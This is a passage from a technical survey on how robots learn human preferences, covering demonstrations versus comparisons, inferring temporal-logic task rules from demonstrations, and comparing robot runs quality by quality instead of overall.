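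In a smaller simulation, the network also beat FERL, the method that learns features from traces, in all three tasks where one feature was missing. But Bobu and colleagues had found that FERL beat a different network that learned from raw states, so it is still unclear whether teaching features is worth the effort.

In a user study, 15 people taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each participant used four methods and gave six inputs to each. For the unified method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. When the task was keeping away from the person, the unified method came significantly closer to the ideal trajectory than all three competitors. In the other two tasks, it came significantly closer than a version of the Atari method and another form of inverse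 reinforcement learning, but not significantly closer than plain imitation. Participants rated it as the best learner, though not as easier to teach. The two methods it beat in all three tasks also took at least five minutes longer, which may have affected how much people liked them. The researchers assigned the tasks and defined the ideal trajectories, so the study didn't test whether the robot could learn a person's own taste.

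### Do demonstrations suit goals and comparisons suit style?

In DemPref, demonstrations provide a rough estimate of all the weights, including those for style, and comparisons provide what Bıyık and colleagues call the "fine-grained aspects." They call the rough estimate a "high-level initialization," but they also describe demonstrations as informative about the style and timing of a robot's motions. DemPref therefore doesn't imply that people should demonstrate goals and compare styles.

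Basu and colleagues' study is the best evidence for the division because the destination was known, but people's demonstrations did not match the driving style they chose.

The results on goals are less favorable to demonstrations. Palan and colleagues had 15 people teach a real arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. One version of the robot learned from five demonstrations, and another from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In many cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations did not try to reach the goal. It had learned too large a penalty for approaching the block, and when the block stood closer than it had in training, the penalty outweighed the goal. Participants had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. They judged the robot trained partly on comparisons significantly better at the task. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who cannot reach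 across a table. All of this person's demonstrations will stop short of the goal, but the person can easily compare two trajectories that reach it.

Comparisons aren't always the best way to teach motion either. Mehta and Losey simulated people with motion preferences, who wanted a cup carried low or kept away from a laptop. With six inputs, corrections taught the robot arm better than comparisons did, both alone and combined with demonstrations. In a study by Avaei and colleagues, most of the people who guided an arm by hand also taught it a path they liked without comparing anything.

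The level of a preference thus seems to matter less than whether the person can produce the behavior and whether they want the machine to copy it. People who guide a robot arm around an obstacle by hand usually meet both conditions, but with a keyboard they may not manage the movement at all. Drivers can demonstrate their own driving style, but many apparently want their car to drive differently.

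It is unclear what a robot should do when a person's demonstrations and choices conflict. Suppose someone drives with a headway of 1 second but, as a passenger, prefers 2 seconds. The unified method requires only that the demonstration score higher than *nearby* alternatives, so its network can learn a reward with a small peak at 1 second and a higher one at 2. The optimizer might then stop at the lower peak. Mehta and Losey suggest that a robot could learn which kinds of feedback are biased, but their simulations could not test this because the simulated people based all their feedback on one reward function. The data from Basu and colleagues' two sessions would suit such a test because they include each person's recorded driving and the same person's blind choice among styles.

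## A drink-serving arm and a quadrotor: learning task rules together with motion costs

The driving studies could take the destination as given and learn only the driving style. Many household tasks have several steps, and a robot may have to learn those steps from the same demonstrations that show it how to move. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson do this for a seven-joint arm that serves drinks. The arm should press a faucet's button to fill a cup, grasp the cup and deliver it to a customer. It should keep the cup upright after grasping it and avoid wasted movement throughout the task.

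Chou and colleagues write the rules of the task as a formula in temporal logic, which a run either satisfies or violates. They represent motion preferences as a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, and use it to rank the runs that satisfy the rules. Unlike the coffee robot, a robot using this method doesn't have to learn how much success is worth, because no amount of smooth movement can make up for breaking a rule.

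### Eventually, always and until

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, builds formulas out of propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment of a run. The drink task needs four of them: *pressed*, *grasped*, *delivered* and *upright*. Three operators place propositions in time:

- "Eventually A" means that A is true now or at some later moment.
- "Always A" means that A is true now and at every later moment.
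- "A until B" means that B becomes true at some moment and A is true at every moment before that.

The rules for the drink are then:

1. (not grasped) until pressed
2. (not delivered) until grasped
3. eventually delivered
4. always (if grasped, then always upright)

A run has to satisfy all four:

| Run | Broken rule |
|---|---|
| Press, grasp, deliver with the cup upright | none |
| Grasp, press, deliver with the cup upright | 1 |
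| Press, grasp, stop | 3 |
| Press, grasp, deliver with the cup tilted | 4 |

Rules 1 and 2 fix the order of the steps, rule 3 is the goal, and rule 4 is about movement. The formula covers every level, but only in yes-or-no terms, so a rule about tilt needs a cutoff. If the cutoff is 10 degrees, a cup tilted 9 degrees counts the same as an upright one, and a cup tilted 11 degrees makes the whole run fail. If a person prefers less tilt to more, a term in the cost function would fit better.

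The robot must learn three things from the demonstrations. The first is the structure of the formula, meaning which propositions it contains and which operators connect them. The second is the region each proposition refers to, such as how close the hand must be to count as at the button, or how far the cup can lean and still count as upright. The third is the set of weights in the motion cost. A different kitchen would change the regions but not the structure, so it makes sense to learn them separately.

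### What a bend in the path reveals

To learn the regions and the weights, Chou and colleagues assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the movement would lower its cost without breaking a rule. If a path bends where a straight line would have had a lower cost, some rule must prevent the path from being straighter.

A made-up path starts at (0, 0), passes through a middle point at (2, 1) and ends at (4, 0). Its cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two steps, which is 5 + 5 = 10. With the middle point at (2, 0), the cost would be 8. At (2, 1), the gradient of the cost (the direction in which it rises fastest) is (0, 4), straight up, so the person could have lowered the cost by moving the point down. Since they didn't, the boundary of some region must run through (2, 1), and it must be horizontal there, because otherwise the person could have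 lowered the cost by sliding the point along the boundary.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions state this in general. If a rule requires g(x) ≤ 0, a locally best point x satisfies

∇cost(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λ·g(x) = 0.

The number λ measures how strongly the rule counteracts the cost. Away from the rule's boundary, λ must be zero, so the gradient of the cost must also be zero. In the example, the rule is 1 − y ≤ 0 and λ is 4.

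The same conditions also give information about the weights. Suppose the cost of a movement is a·(sideways distance)² + b·(upward distance)², and a hand starting at (0, 0) has to reach the sloping line x + y = 4. With equal weights, the lowest-cost point on the line is (2, 2). If a person reaches it at (3, 1), their weight on upward movement must be three times their weight on sideways movement, because the conditions require 3a = b. But equal weights would also explain (3, 1) if the boundary were the steeper line 3x + y = 10. When neither the region nor the weights are known, the robot has to fit both at once, and it may need several demonstrations to tell such explanations apart.

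A bend also doesn't show what kind of rule caused it. The point at (2, 1) may be there because an obstacle lies below it, or because the person had to visit a region above it. Both rules have the same boundary and push the path in the same direction. A second demonstration from (0, 3) to (4, 3) would help tell them apart. It can run straight if there is only an obstacle below y = 1, but it has to dip if the person must visit the band between y = 1 and y = 2.

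By the same reasoning, the robot learns motion rules about tilt only where tilting would have been convenient. If the easiest movement keeps the cup upright anyway, the demonstration is equally consistent with having a rule about tilt and having none.

### Refuting a formula with a cheaper plan

Local optimality is enough to find regions once the structure is known, but it gives little information about the structure itself. If someone makes a pointless trip to the faucet button but moves perfectly on the way there and back, the path is still locally optimal, because no small change to it removes the trip.

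Chou and colleagues therefore also make an assumption about the person's whole plan: its cost is at most a chosen fraction δ above that of the best plan the rules allow. This lets a computer test a formula by looking for a better plan:

1. Propose a formula that every demonstration satisfies, together with regions that meet the local conditions. Start with short formulas.
2. For each demonstration, search for the cheapest trajectory that satisfies the formula in the same situation.
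3. If that trajectory is cheaper than the demonstration by more than δ allows, it is a counterexample. Require the next formula to reject it, and return to step 1.
4. If there is no counterexample, stop.

With made-up costs, the search might go like this for the drink task. The person presses the button, grasps the cup and delivers it, at a cost of 10. The first proposed formula, "eventually delivered", allows a trajectory that goes straight to the customer at a cost of 4. A person who only had to reach the customer would hardly have chosen a trajectory costing 10, so this formula fails. The second proposal requires the button, the cup and the delivery, with the cup before the delivery. The cheapest trajectory now collects the cup first because it is nearer, then presses the button, and costs 8. If δ is 0.2, a person whose cheapest trajectory costs 8 would choose one costing at most 9.6,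 so this formula fails too. The third proposal puts the button before the cup. The cheapest trajectory then costs 10, the same as the demonstration, and the search ends.

Many other methods for learning formulas need examples of failure, so someone would have to spill the drink or crash the drone on purpose. This method generates the failures by computer, much as Abbeel and Ng's loop generated policies for the expert to outperform.

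If δ is too large, the robot can miss a rule. At 0.3, a person whose best plan costs 8 could follow one that costs up to 10.4. The demonstration at 10 would then be an acceptable, slightly clumsy way to follow the second formula, and the robot would never learn that the button comes first. If δ is too small, the robot mistakes clumsiness for a rule and assumes that a person who wandered over to the window had to go there. Demonstrations alone don't show how clumsy a person is, so someone has to choose δ in advance.

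Chou and colleagues also define a weaker assumption, spec-optimality. Under this assumption, if the person enters or avoids a region at some moment, and the movement would otherwise have had a lower motion cost, the rules must require that choice. The robot can check this on the demonstration without planning a new trajectory. This rules out pointless trips but doesn't determine the order of necessary ones, because swapping two visits produces a different plan rather than a small change to the demonstrated one.

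Even the full search can't always determine whether a task must be done in a particular order. Chou and colleagues give the example of a single demonstration of getting a mug and then coffee, which doesn't show whether that order was required. If the mug is on the way to the coffee, for instance, picking it up first is most efficient with or without a rule. To learn whether there is a rule, the robot would have to see the task in a kitchen with a different layout.

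### The arm and the quadrotor

For the drink task, the researchers recorded two suboptimal demonstrations in virtual reality. The search went through three candidate formulas, taking about 30 minutes for each. Only the third included the rule that the arm must press the button before it grasps the cup, so a robot following either of the first two could have delivered an empty cup. Both of those formulas were consistent with the demonstrations, so a check for consistency alone would have accepted either one.

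The other robot was a simulated quadrotor drone that had to visit certain regions and avoid a building. From four demonstrations, the method recovered the structure of the formula and the weights of the motion cost exactly, in 44 minutes. With only one demonstration, it labeled a region the drone should visit as an obstacle and the building as a place to visit. A likely reason is that a path that bends close to a building looks much like one meant to reach it. The resulting formula fits the single demonstration, but a drone that followed it would aim for the building.

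Both results depend on the researchers knowing the true formula, which let them see by comparison that the labels were swapped.

### What the theorems guarantee

Chou and colleagues prove that their search will find a formula that explains the demonstrations if their language contains one. A formula explains the demonstrations if every demonstration satisfies it and no trajectory it allows has a lower cost by more than the margin. The proof assumes that the demonstrations follow the rules, are locally optimal and stay within the margin, and that the planner finds a lower-cost trajectory whenever there is one. This last assumption is demanding for an arm with seven joints, and if the planner misses a counterexample, the search keeps a wrong formula.

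The method marks a place as inside a region only if every region that fits the demonstrations contains it, and as outside only if none of them does. Under the assumptions of a separate theorem, these marks are never wrong, though with few demonstrations they may cover only a small area.

When the motion cost is also unknown, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose a person's path is 10 meters long and has no sharp turns, and the computer finds an 8-meter path with one sharp turn. The shorter path refutes the formula only if the turn adds less to the cost than 2 meters of travel. A counterexample therefore rules out a formula only for certain cost weights, and the search has to consider the same formula again with others. Because the weights can vary continuously, the search may never end.

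These guarantees cover only consistency with the demonstrations. When several formulas explain the data, the search may stop at one that isn't what the person had in mind. Ozay has since studied how much data would be enough. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) show which trajectories suffice to identify a reward machine, which tracks the stage a task has reached and rewards the robot accordingly. Their learner can also request the continuation of a trajectory. So far, they have demonstrated this only in simple grid worlds.

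### Forks before spoons

Searching for plans with a lower motion cost works only if the person's effort is evidence about the rules. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) look for regularities in what people do, without using a motion cost. Their formulas combine conditions that must always hold, steps that must eventually happen and steps that must come before others. Their method assigns each formula a probability, which also gives the robot a measure of its uncertainty. The designers have to supply the propositions and the regions, which Chou and colleagues' method can learn.

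Shah and colleagues' model favors formulas with more requirements, because a run is less likely to satisfy them all by chance. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas and one of them has an additional requirement, the demonstration doubles the odds of the longer formula. This makes the robot less likely to choose a formula so weak that every run satisfies it. When the researchers left this feature out, the model preferred simple formulas that captured little of the task.

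In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) tested the model on setting a dinner table. Six people gave 71 demonstrations of placing up to eight pieces without touching a centerpiece. The only true rules about order were that the large plate goes down before the small one and the small one before the bowl. Even with all 71 demonstrations, one version of the model wrongly inferred that the fork must also go down before the spoon, an order that only four demonstrations had broken.

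The model's settings help explain this. The researchers set the penalty so that one demonstration violating a formula cancels the evidence from four that satisfy it. The four exceptions therefore cancel 16 of the other 67 demonstrations, leaving 51 in favor of the fork. This version also had a prior that favored long sequences of steps. With a prior that favored them less, the true formula was always among the five most probable.

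Shah and colleagues measure success by similarity, which is the number of requirements that the learned and true formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. They report similarity above 90%. The true formula for the table has 12 requirements (one for the centerpiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order of pairs of pieces), so a formula with all 12 plus the rule about the fork scores 12/13, or 92%. They regard such extra orderings as harmless because a robot that follows them still sets the table correctly. That seems right for cutlery, but a robot that doesn't put down a spoon because it can't find a fork would be annoying, and in other tasks a needless delay could matter more.

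Chou and colleagues' method would probably not have made this mistake. If the fork and the spoon are equally easy to reach, putting the spoon down first saves no effort, so no easier trajectory would require the method to add a fork-first rule to its formula. But if the fork were farther away and people still fetched it first out of habit, the spoon-first plan would take less effort, and the method would learn the habit as a rule. Shah and colleagues' model can learn a habit as a rule whether or not the habit takes effort.

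A method can also treat effort as evidence rather than proof. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts a probabilistic form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how likely each specification is, given the demonstrations. An imperfect demonstration can then make a specification less likely without ruling it out.

### Changing the scene

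Another way to find out what a robot has learned is to change the scene and see how its judgments change. In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) had people guide an arm holding a pepper shaker across a cluttered table. Each demonstrator acted as one of three types. Careful demonstrators avoided every object, normal ones avoided only cups and glasses, and aggressive ones took the shortest path. They gave good and bad examples, from which a neural network learned to predict which trajectories were valid for each type. It was right on 99% of unseen trajectories when trained on nine trajectories per scene, and on 72% when trained on one per scene.

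The network produces no formula, so Angelov and colleagues tested it by adding an object to the picture at random and measuring how likely it then was to accept a random trajectory:

| Type | Nothing added | Bowl | Plate | Cutlery | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 43% | 27% | 28% | 31% | 30% |
| Normal | 62% | 62% | 63% | 62% | 48% |
| Aggressive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

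For the normal type, only the glass made a difference, which matches the rule those demonstrators followed. This is stronger evidence that the network learned the rule than its 99% accuracy, because a network could be accurate by relying on something that tends to appear near glasses. The test also suits preferences about movement, since nobody had to specify how far from a glass is far enough. But it requires a list of objects to try. If the demonstrators had been avoiding a wet patch on the table, adding bowls and glasses would not have revealed it. The test shows only what the network learned. In this experiment, the researchers knew what it should have learned because they had assigned the types themselves.

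### Language models that propose formulas

Searching through formulas is slow, so recent methods do part of it with models that already encode something about how tasks usually go. In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model a video of a task, which can show a person or even an animal instead of the robot. The model lists the events and writes formulas in signal temporal logic, leaving the numbers blank. For pushing a cube, one formula requires the cube to move toward the goal, then reach it, then come to rest. Successful runs by the robot supply the numbers that set the time limits and the regions, such as how close counts as "near."

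The program fits the numbers to 70% of the successful runs and uses the other 30% to discard formulas that don't hold for them. This removes rules that are too strict, but it can't remove a rule that successful runs happen to satisfy, like the rule about the fork that nearly all of Shah and colleagues' demonstrations satisfied. In four simulated manipulation tasks, robots trained on the resulting rewards reached a successful state at some point in 85.8% of runs ("eventually at the goal") and were still in one at the end of 67.0% ("eventually always at the goal"). With the simulator's built-in rewards, the figures were 81.5% and 59.5%.

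The vision-language model may use only a fixed list of propositions, and must flag anything important in the video that the list lacks. This precaution is sensible because robots readily fit a push to whatever features they have. The list for manipulation covers grasping, releasing, being near something and reaching the goal, but not tilt, so it could not express the rule about keeping a cup upright.

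*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions as computer code and improves them through an evolutionary search guided by expert trajectories. People can inspect the code, as they can a formula, and it can also express gradual preferences, such as a penalty that grows with tilt.

Someone still has to check that the specification is the right one, however it was produced. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about LIMP, a system that translates written instructions into temporal logic and plans the robot's behavior from the result. The plan is correct only relative to the translation, the objects the system has matched to the words, and its model of the robot's actions. Someone has to inspect these to determine whether they express what the user meant. That is a poor option for most people, given that Siu and colleagues' participants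 were bad at judging formulas even when the formulas were translated into English.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, ask people to judge runs instead. Their program lists every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the answers so far. It picks two that disagree and constructs a run that satisfies only one of them, and a person says whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula. In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. One candidate formula requires only that some delivery follows every pickup. A run with two pickups and then a delivery satisfies this formula, so the person's "no" eliminates it. As in Chou and colleagues' search, a constructed run distinguishes two formulas, but here a person decides which one is wrong, so the method needs no assumption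 about effort.

The program can also prompt the user to explain in plain language what is wrong. In the example, the hint that a delivery should follow a pickup reduced the number of runs to judge from 20 to 16. When the program compared all the candidates, even millions of them, it found all 36 target formulas and needed on average fewer than seven questions per formula beyond an initial ten labeled runs.

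A simulated teacher gave all the answers and never mislabeled a run. People would sometimes make mistakes, and one wrong answer permanently removes the correct formula from the list. The runs were also sequences of named events, such as "pickup" and "deliver," which left out everything between the events, including how the robot carried the object.

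## Comparing robot behavior quality by quality instead of overall

A person can recognize a good backflip without being able to describe one as a list of events. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips by comparing short clips, without a hand-written reward function. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. The researchers made all of these comparisons themselves.

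Contractors made most of the comparisons for the standard tasks. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the simulator's own reward functions. A four-legged robot called Ant did better with people's answers than with answers that a program computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed.

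### A trade-off in the instructions

The instructions ranked the qualities that contractors should look for. For Ant, standing upright came first, and speed was the tiebreaker. For Hopper, moving to the right came first, and if two clips were "roughly tied" on that, the one with the higher robot won. The researchers had therefore already decided how contractors should trade height against distance. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a later user study in which ten experts got the same tiebreaker.

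A rule like this can produce answers that no reward function fits. Suppose "roughly tied" means within 10 cm, and Hopper makes three runs:

| Run | Distance | Height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 cm | 90 cm |
| B | 108 cm | 80 cm |
| C | 116 cm | 70 cm |

A beats B because they went roughly the same distance and A is higher. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because it went 16 cm farther. No reward function can match all three preferences, since it would have to assign A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. The fitted reward will be a compromise that depends on how often each pair was compared.

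### What one answer leaves out

Without such a rule, annotators have to settle the trade-off themselves for every pair. Suppose a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one run, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. In another, it plates the toast neatly but unhygienically picks it up with its gripper. If the annotators split evenly, an overall reward function has to score the two runs equally, as it would identical runs, even though everyone might agree that the first was more hygienic and the second neater.

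Christiano and colleagues' contractors could click "can't tell," but the program discarded those answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that refusing to choose can be rational when qualities conflict, and that the refusal is evidence of the conflict. They propose four possible answers: the first run is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. They aim to recover a separate reward for each quality from these answers, without asking about the qualities one at a time.

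This works less well as the number of qualities grows. The model calculates the probability of each answer from the sum and standard deviation of the differences between two runs. Suppose run A is 3 points better than run B on speed and equal on smoothness and hygiene, so the differences are 3, 0 and 0. If A were instead 1 point worse on speed and 2 points better on the other two, the differences would be −1, 2 and 2. Both sets add up to 3 and have the same standard deviation, so the model predicts the same answers for both.

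The second set comes from replacing each difference with twice the average minus that difference. For two qualities, this replacement only swaps their names. For three or more, it changes what the qualities are, and Drago and colleagues prove that infinitely many other replacements fit the answers equally well. More comparisons of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity.

They also prove that comparisons do determine the sum if they are varied enough, so one overall reward is enough if everyone accepts the same trade-off and can answer consistently. Separate rewards are more useful when the trade-off differs between people or situations, or when people struggle to give one overall answer.

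### More or less of a named quality

Someone may know that a household robot should walk more softly at night even if they can't define a soft footstep. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), engineers teach the robot what softness is, and each user then asks for more or less of it.

The engineers rank clips by one quality at a time, such as softness, without having to decide whether more of it is better. A network learns from these rankings to score how strongly a whole run shows each quality, much as a robot arm learned a feature from traces. A second network then learns a reward function that takes a target strength for each quality and gives more reward to runs closer to the targets. This step needs no further human labels because the first network supplies all the comparisons.

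The user watches a run and asks for a change, such as softer steps. The program finds the right target by binary search. If the softness scores in the training clips range from −8 to 8, it starts at 0. When the user asks for softer steps, it tries 4, and if that is too soft, it tries 2. Three answers narrow the range to an eighth of its original width. The user can adjust several qualities in the same round.

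Guan and colleagues tested this on nine qualities in four simulated tasks. For the walking robot, the qualities were step size and softness. For an arm lifting an object, they were speed and unsteadiness, and for a car changing lanes, how sharply it steered and how far away the following car was. A snake had three, namely its speed, how wide it bent and how much it compressed its body. In each task, the researchers picked 20 target behaviors that were not in the training data and counted how many answers it took to reach them:

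| Task | By quality: success | Answers | Overall: success | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Lifting arm | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | not reported |
| Walker | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

The numbers of answers are averages over successful attempts. They leave out the engineers' work of labeling about 200 clips to learn two qualities. If labeling a clip takes about as much effort as answering a comparison, then on the walker the method starts to save effort with the third user.

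A program simulated all the users' answers, using hand-written measures of each quality. It measured softness by how fast the feet moved and how fast they landed. The experiment therefore shows that users can steer the robot efficiently if they mean the same thing by "soft" as the engineers did, but a user who means "quiet" might not get the behavior they want.

The robot failed more often when the target was near an extreme. In one case, the program raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps didn't get longer, and the search got stuck. Guan and colleagues could trace these failures to the second network because the first network's scores rose with the hand-written measures even at the extremes. They could check each quality separately because each had its own score.

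Another version, which doesn't use target scores, learns to make a small but noticeable change in one quality while leaving the rest alone. It can handle an open-ended list of qualities, but it was less reliable, with success rates from 55% to 95%. An attempt to discover qualities without labels grouped similar-looking clips together but found no meaningful order among them.

### Letting annotators name the qualities

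Engineers may not think of everything that users care about. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that ordinary comparisons don't let people explain their reasons, so they have the robot learn from descriptions of how a run should differ. Their method still combines all the qualities into one overall reward. Marcel Torne, Anubha Mahajan, Abhijnya Bhat and Chelsea Finn keep them separate in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (June 2026).

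Annotators watch two complete runs side by side and say which is better on each of several qualities. For the toast task, they chose the qualities and described them in their own words. They compared 295 pairs of runs and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair, under 41 different labels. Many of the labels were near-synonyms for a few concerns, such as speed, hygiene and how well the robot plated the toast.

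One reward model learns all the qualities. It takes the name of a quality as text, along with the camera images from a run, and returns a score. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ log σ((2yₖ − 1) · (r(τᵢ | lₖ) − r(τⱼ | lₖ))),

where the sum covers every pair and every quality that the annotator judged for that pair. The terms are:

- τᵢ and τⱼ are the two runs.
- lₖ is the name of the quality, such as "hygiene."
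- r(τ | l) is the model's score for run τ on quality l.
- yₖ is 1 if the annotator preferred τᵢ on that quality and 0 if they preferred τⱼ. The factor 2yₖ − 1 is then 1 or −1, so the product is positive when the scores agree with the annotator.

Apart from the name lₖ, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the model gives the clean but clumsy run 1.5 for hygiene and 0.5 for plating, and gives the neat but unhygienic run 0.5 for hygiene and 1.5 for plating. Both of the annotator's answers agree with these scores, and each adds −log σ(1) = 0.31 to the loss. If the two hygiene scores were swapped, the hygiene answer would add 1.31. An overall reward trained on evenly split answers does best by scoring the two runs equally, which adds 0.69 per answer.

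The reward model scores each time step using everything the cameras have recorded so far, and a run's score is the sum of these scores. The earlier recordings matter for a quality like hygiene, because if the robot touches the toast, that still counts later in the run. Torne and colleagues built the reward model on a pretrained vision-language model so that annotators' answers about "fast" could also inform its scores for "speed." When annotators call two runs equal on a quality, the method drops the answer, whereas Christiano and colleagues counted ties as a 50-50 preference.

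### A policy that takes scores as instructions

The policy learns from good and bad runs alike, with each run's scores attached. It minimizes

−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, l₁, r(τ | l₁), …, l_K, r(τ | l_K)),

where aₜ is the action taken at time t, sₜ is the state, and l₁ to l_K are the qualities chosen for policy training. The policy thereby learns which actions go with which scores. Afterwards, someone can ask for a run with high scores. For toast, the researchers reduced the annotators' 41 labels to five qualities: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and plating.

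The program rescales the scores so that 0 is the average for the runs collected so far and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If the average raw score for smoothness is 12 and the standard deviation is 4, a run with a raw score of 18 gets 1.5. The program then rounds the scores to one decimal place and includes them as text in the policy's instructions.

The robot can then make new runs for annotators to compare, and both models can train again. While a robot was learning to fold shorts, annotators first focused on whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot folded reliably, more of their answers were about wrinkles and the final alignment. The paper is inconsistent about whether these annotators wrote their own qualities or chose from a list, so it is unclear whether they came up with new criteria or only used the existing ones differently.

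It is useful to keep judging new runs during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The early runs contained too little evidence about the rest of the game to train the reward function well.

### Results on real robots

Torne and colleagues tested each method 20 times on each of four real tasks. To compare their method fairly with overall comparisons, they trained one version on the same number of pairs and another on about the same number of answers:

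| Training | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation with added successful runs | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall comparisons, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall comparisons, more answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Comparisons by quality | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

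Comparing by quality beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average. That method, imitation with added successful runs, used no comparisons. More overall answers hardly helped, even though they took annotators longer to give. An answer about one quality took a little over half as long as an overall answer, because annotators could judge several qualities after watching a pair once. Five such answers still take about 2.7 times as long as one overall answer, so the savings depend on whether all five are useful.

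The cube task favors the new method because the robot has to put a cube into whichever of three bowls the researchers request, and a policy with one overall score has no clear way to receive that request. The other methods scored between 19% and 43%, roughly what guessing would produce. Without this task, comparisons by quality average 73% and imitation with added successful runs averages 40%, still a large lead of 33 points.

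The evidence is also stronger for some of the remaining tasks than for others. On toast, the gap between 70% and 30% is unlikely to be due to chance. On shorts, the lead over overall comparisons is 25 points, but each figure has a standard error of about 10 points, so the lead is still uncertain after 20 runs per method.

These success rates are only indirect evidence about how the robots moved. Torne and colleagues observed that robots trained only on success put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. For table setting, they also measured how often the robot got the formality of the layout wrong, and these errors fell to zero over several rounds of training. They did not report having people compare the final robots on smoothness or carefulness, which would have checked more directly whether the learned scores for those qualities matched what the annotators intended.

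### A fast run to the right peg

Separate scores may allow a robot to combine qualities that it has never seen together. In a simulated task, a robot had to put a nut on one of two pegs. Its demonstrations covered three of the four combinations:

| | Left peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | demonstrated | never demonstrated |
| Slow | demonstrated | demonstrated |

When the researchers asked for both the right peg and high speed, the policy succeeded every time and took an average of 253 time steps. The other policy, trained on the same number of overall comparisons, succeeded 95% of the time and took 392 steps. The first policy had learned what "fast" meant from demonstrations for the left peg and could apply it to the right peg.

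The same policy could also put the nut on the left peg, again succeeding every time, in 242 steps. A policy trained on overall comparisons reached the left peg in 97% of runs but took 376 steps. Asking for a low overall score was perhaps enough to select the left peg, but a single score cannot set the peg and the speed independently.

In the other simulated task, comparing by quality had almost no advantage. A robot had to put bread and then a can into the right boxes without dropping either. It succeeded in 84% of attempts (standard error 9 points) when trained with comparisons by quality, and in 79% (standard error 6 points) when trained with the same number of overall answers. With only three training runs per method, this difference could easily be due to chance.

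A likely reason is that the qualities in this task hardly conflict. Annotators judged the order, whether the robot placed each object and whether it dropped each one, and a successful run does well on all three. Someone who wants the task done correctly can therefore compare runs overall without trading one quality off against another. The toast task had more conflicts, and overall comparisons did worst there. Two simulated tasks and four real ones are too few to establish this, but the results suggest that separate questions help more for judging motion and finish than for judging whether the robot met a clear goal.

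The task also shows that the policy's training matters as much as the questions. One alternative used the same reward model as the new method but averaged the scores and trained the policy to imitate high-scoring runs more closely. It succeeded only 18% of the time, far less than the policy instructed with a single overall score. Most of the new method's lead over this alternative must therefore come from giving the policy a score to aim for, rather than having several scores.

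In both simulations, the reward model had a separate output for each quality instead of taking the quality's name as input. The results are therefore evidence for keeping the rewards separate, but not for letting annotators describe qualities in their own words.

### Somebody still chooses the trade-off

Separate scores postpone the question of how to trade one quality against another. Suppose a table-setting robot has made three kinds of runs:

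| Run | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 2 | −1 |
| Balanced | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | −1 | 2 |

An operator who asks for scores of 1 and 1 will probably get the balanced run, but scores of 2 and 2 call for a run that nobody has seen and that may be physically impossible. The policy might then produce a good new combination, as it did with the pegs, or do something unpredictable. Torne and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the scores, and they leave automating this to future work.

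A high score also doesn't guarantee high quality. If the robot touched the toast with its gripper in every recorded run, a hygiene score of 2 would mean only that the robot touched it less than usual. The policy also accepts only the qualities it trained with, so a diner who wants less noise can't ask for it by typing the name of a new quality.

One alternative is to state the trade-off with weights. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each comparison comes with a list of weights for the qualities, and the answer applies only to those weights. The policy takes weights as its input instead of target scores. In the example, weights of 0.5 each give the hurried run a total of 0.5, the balanced run 1 and the slow run 0.5. With weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for care, the hurried run has the highest total, 1.4. Weights can't specify an impossible combination,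 because they only rank the runs the robot can make. But annotators have to judge each pair as if, say, speed mattered exactly four times as much as care, which seems harder than saying which run was faster.

### Pushing one quality further

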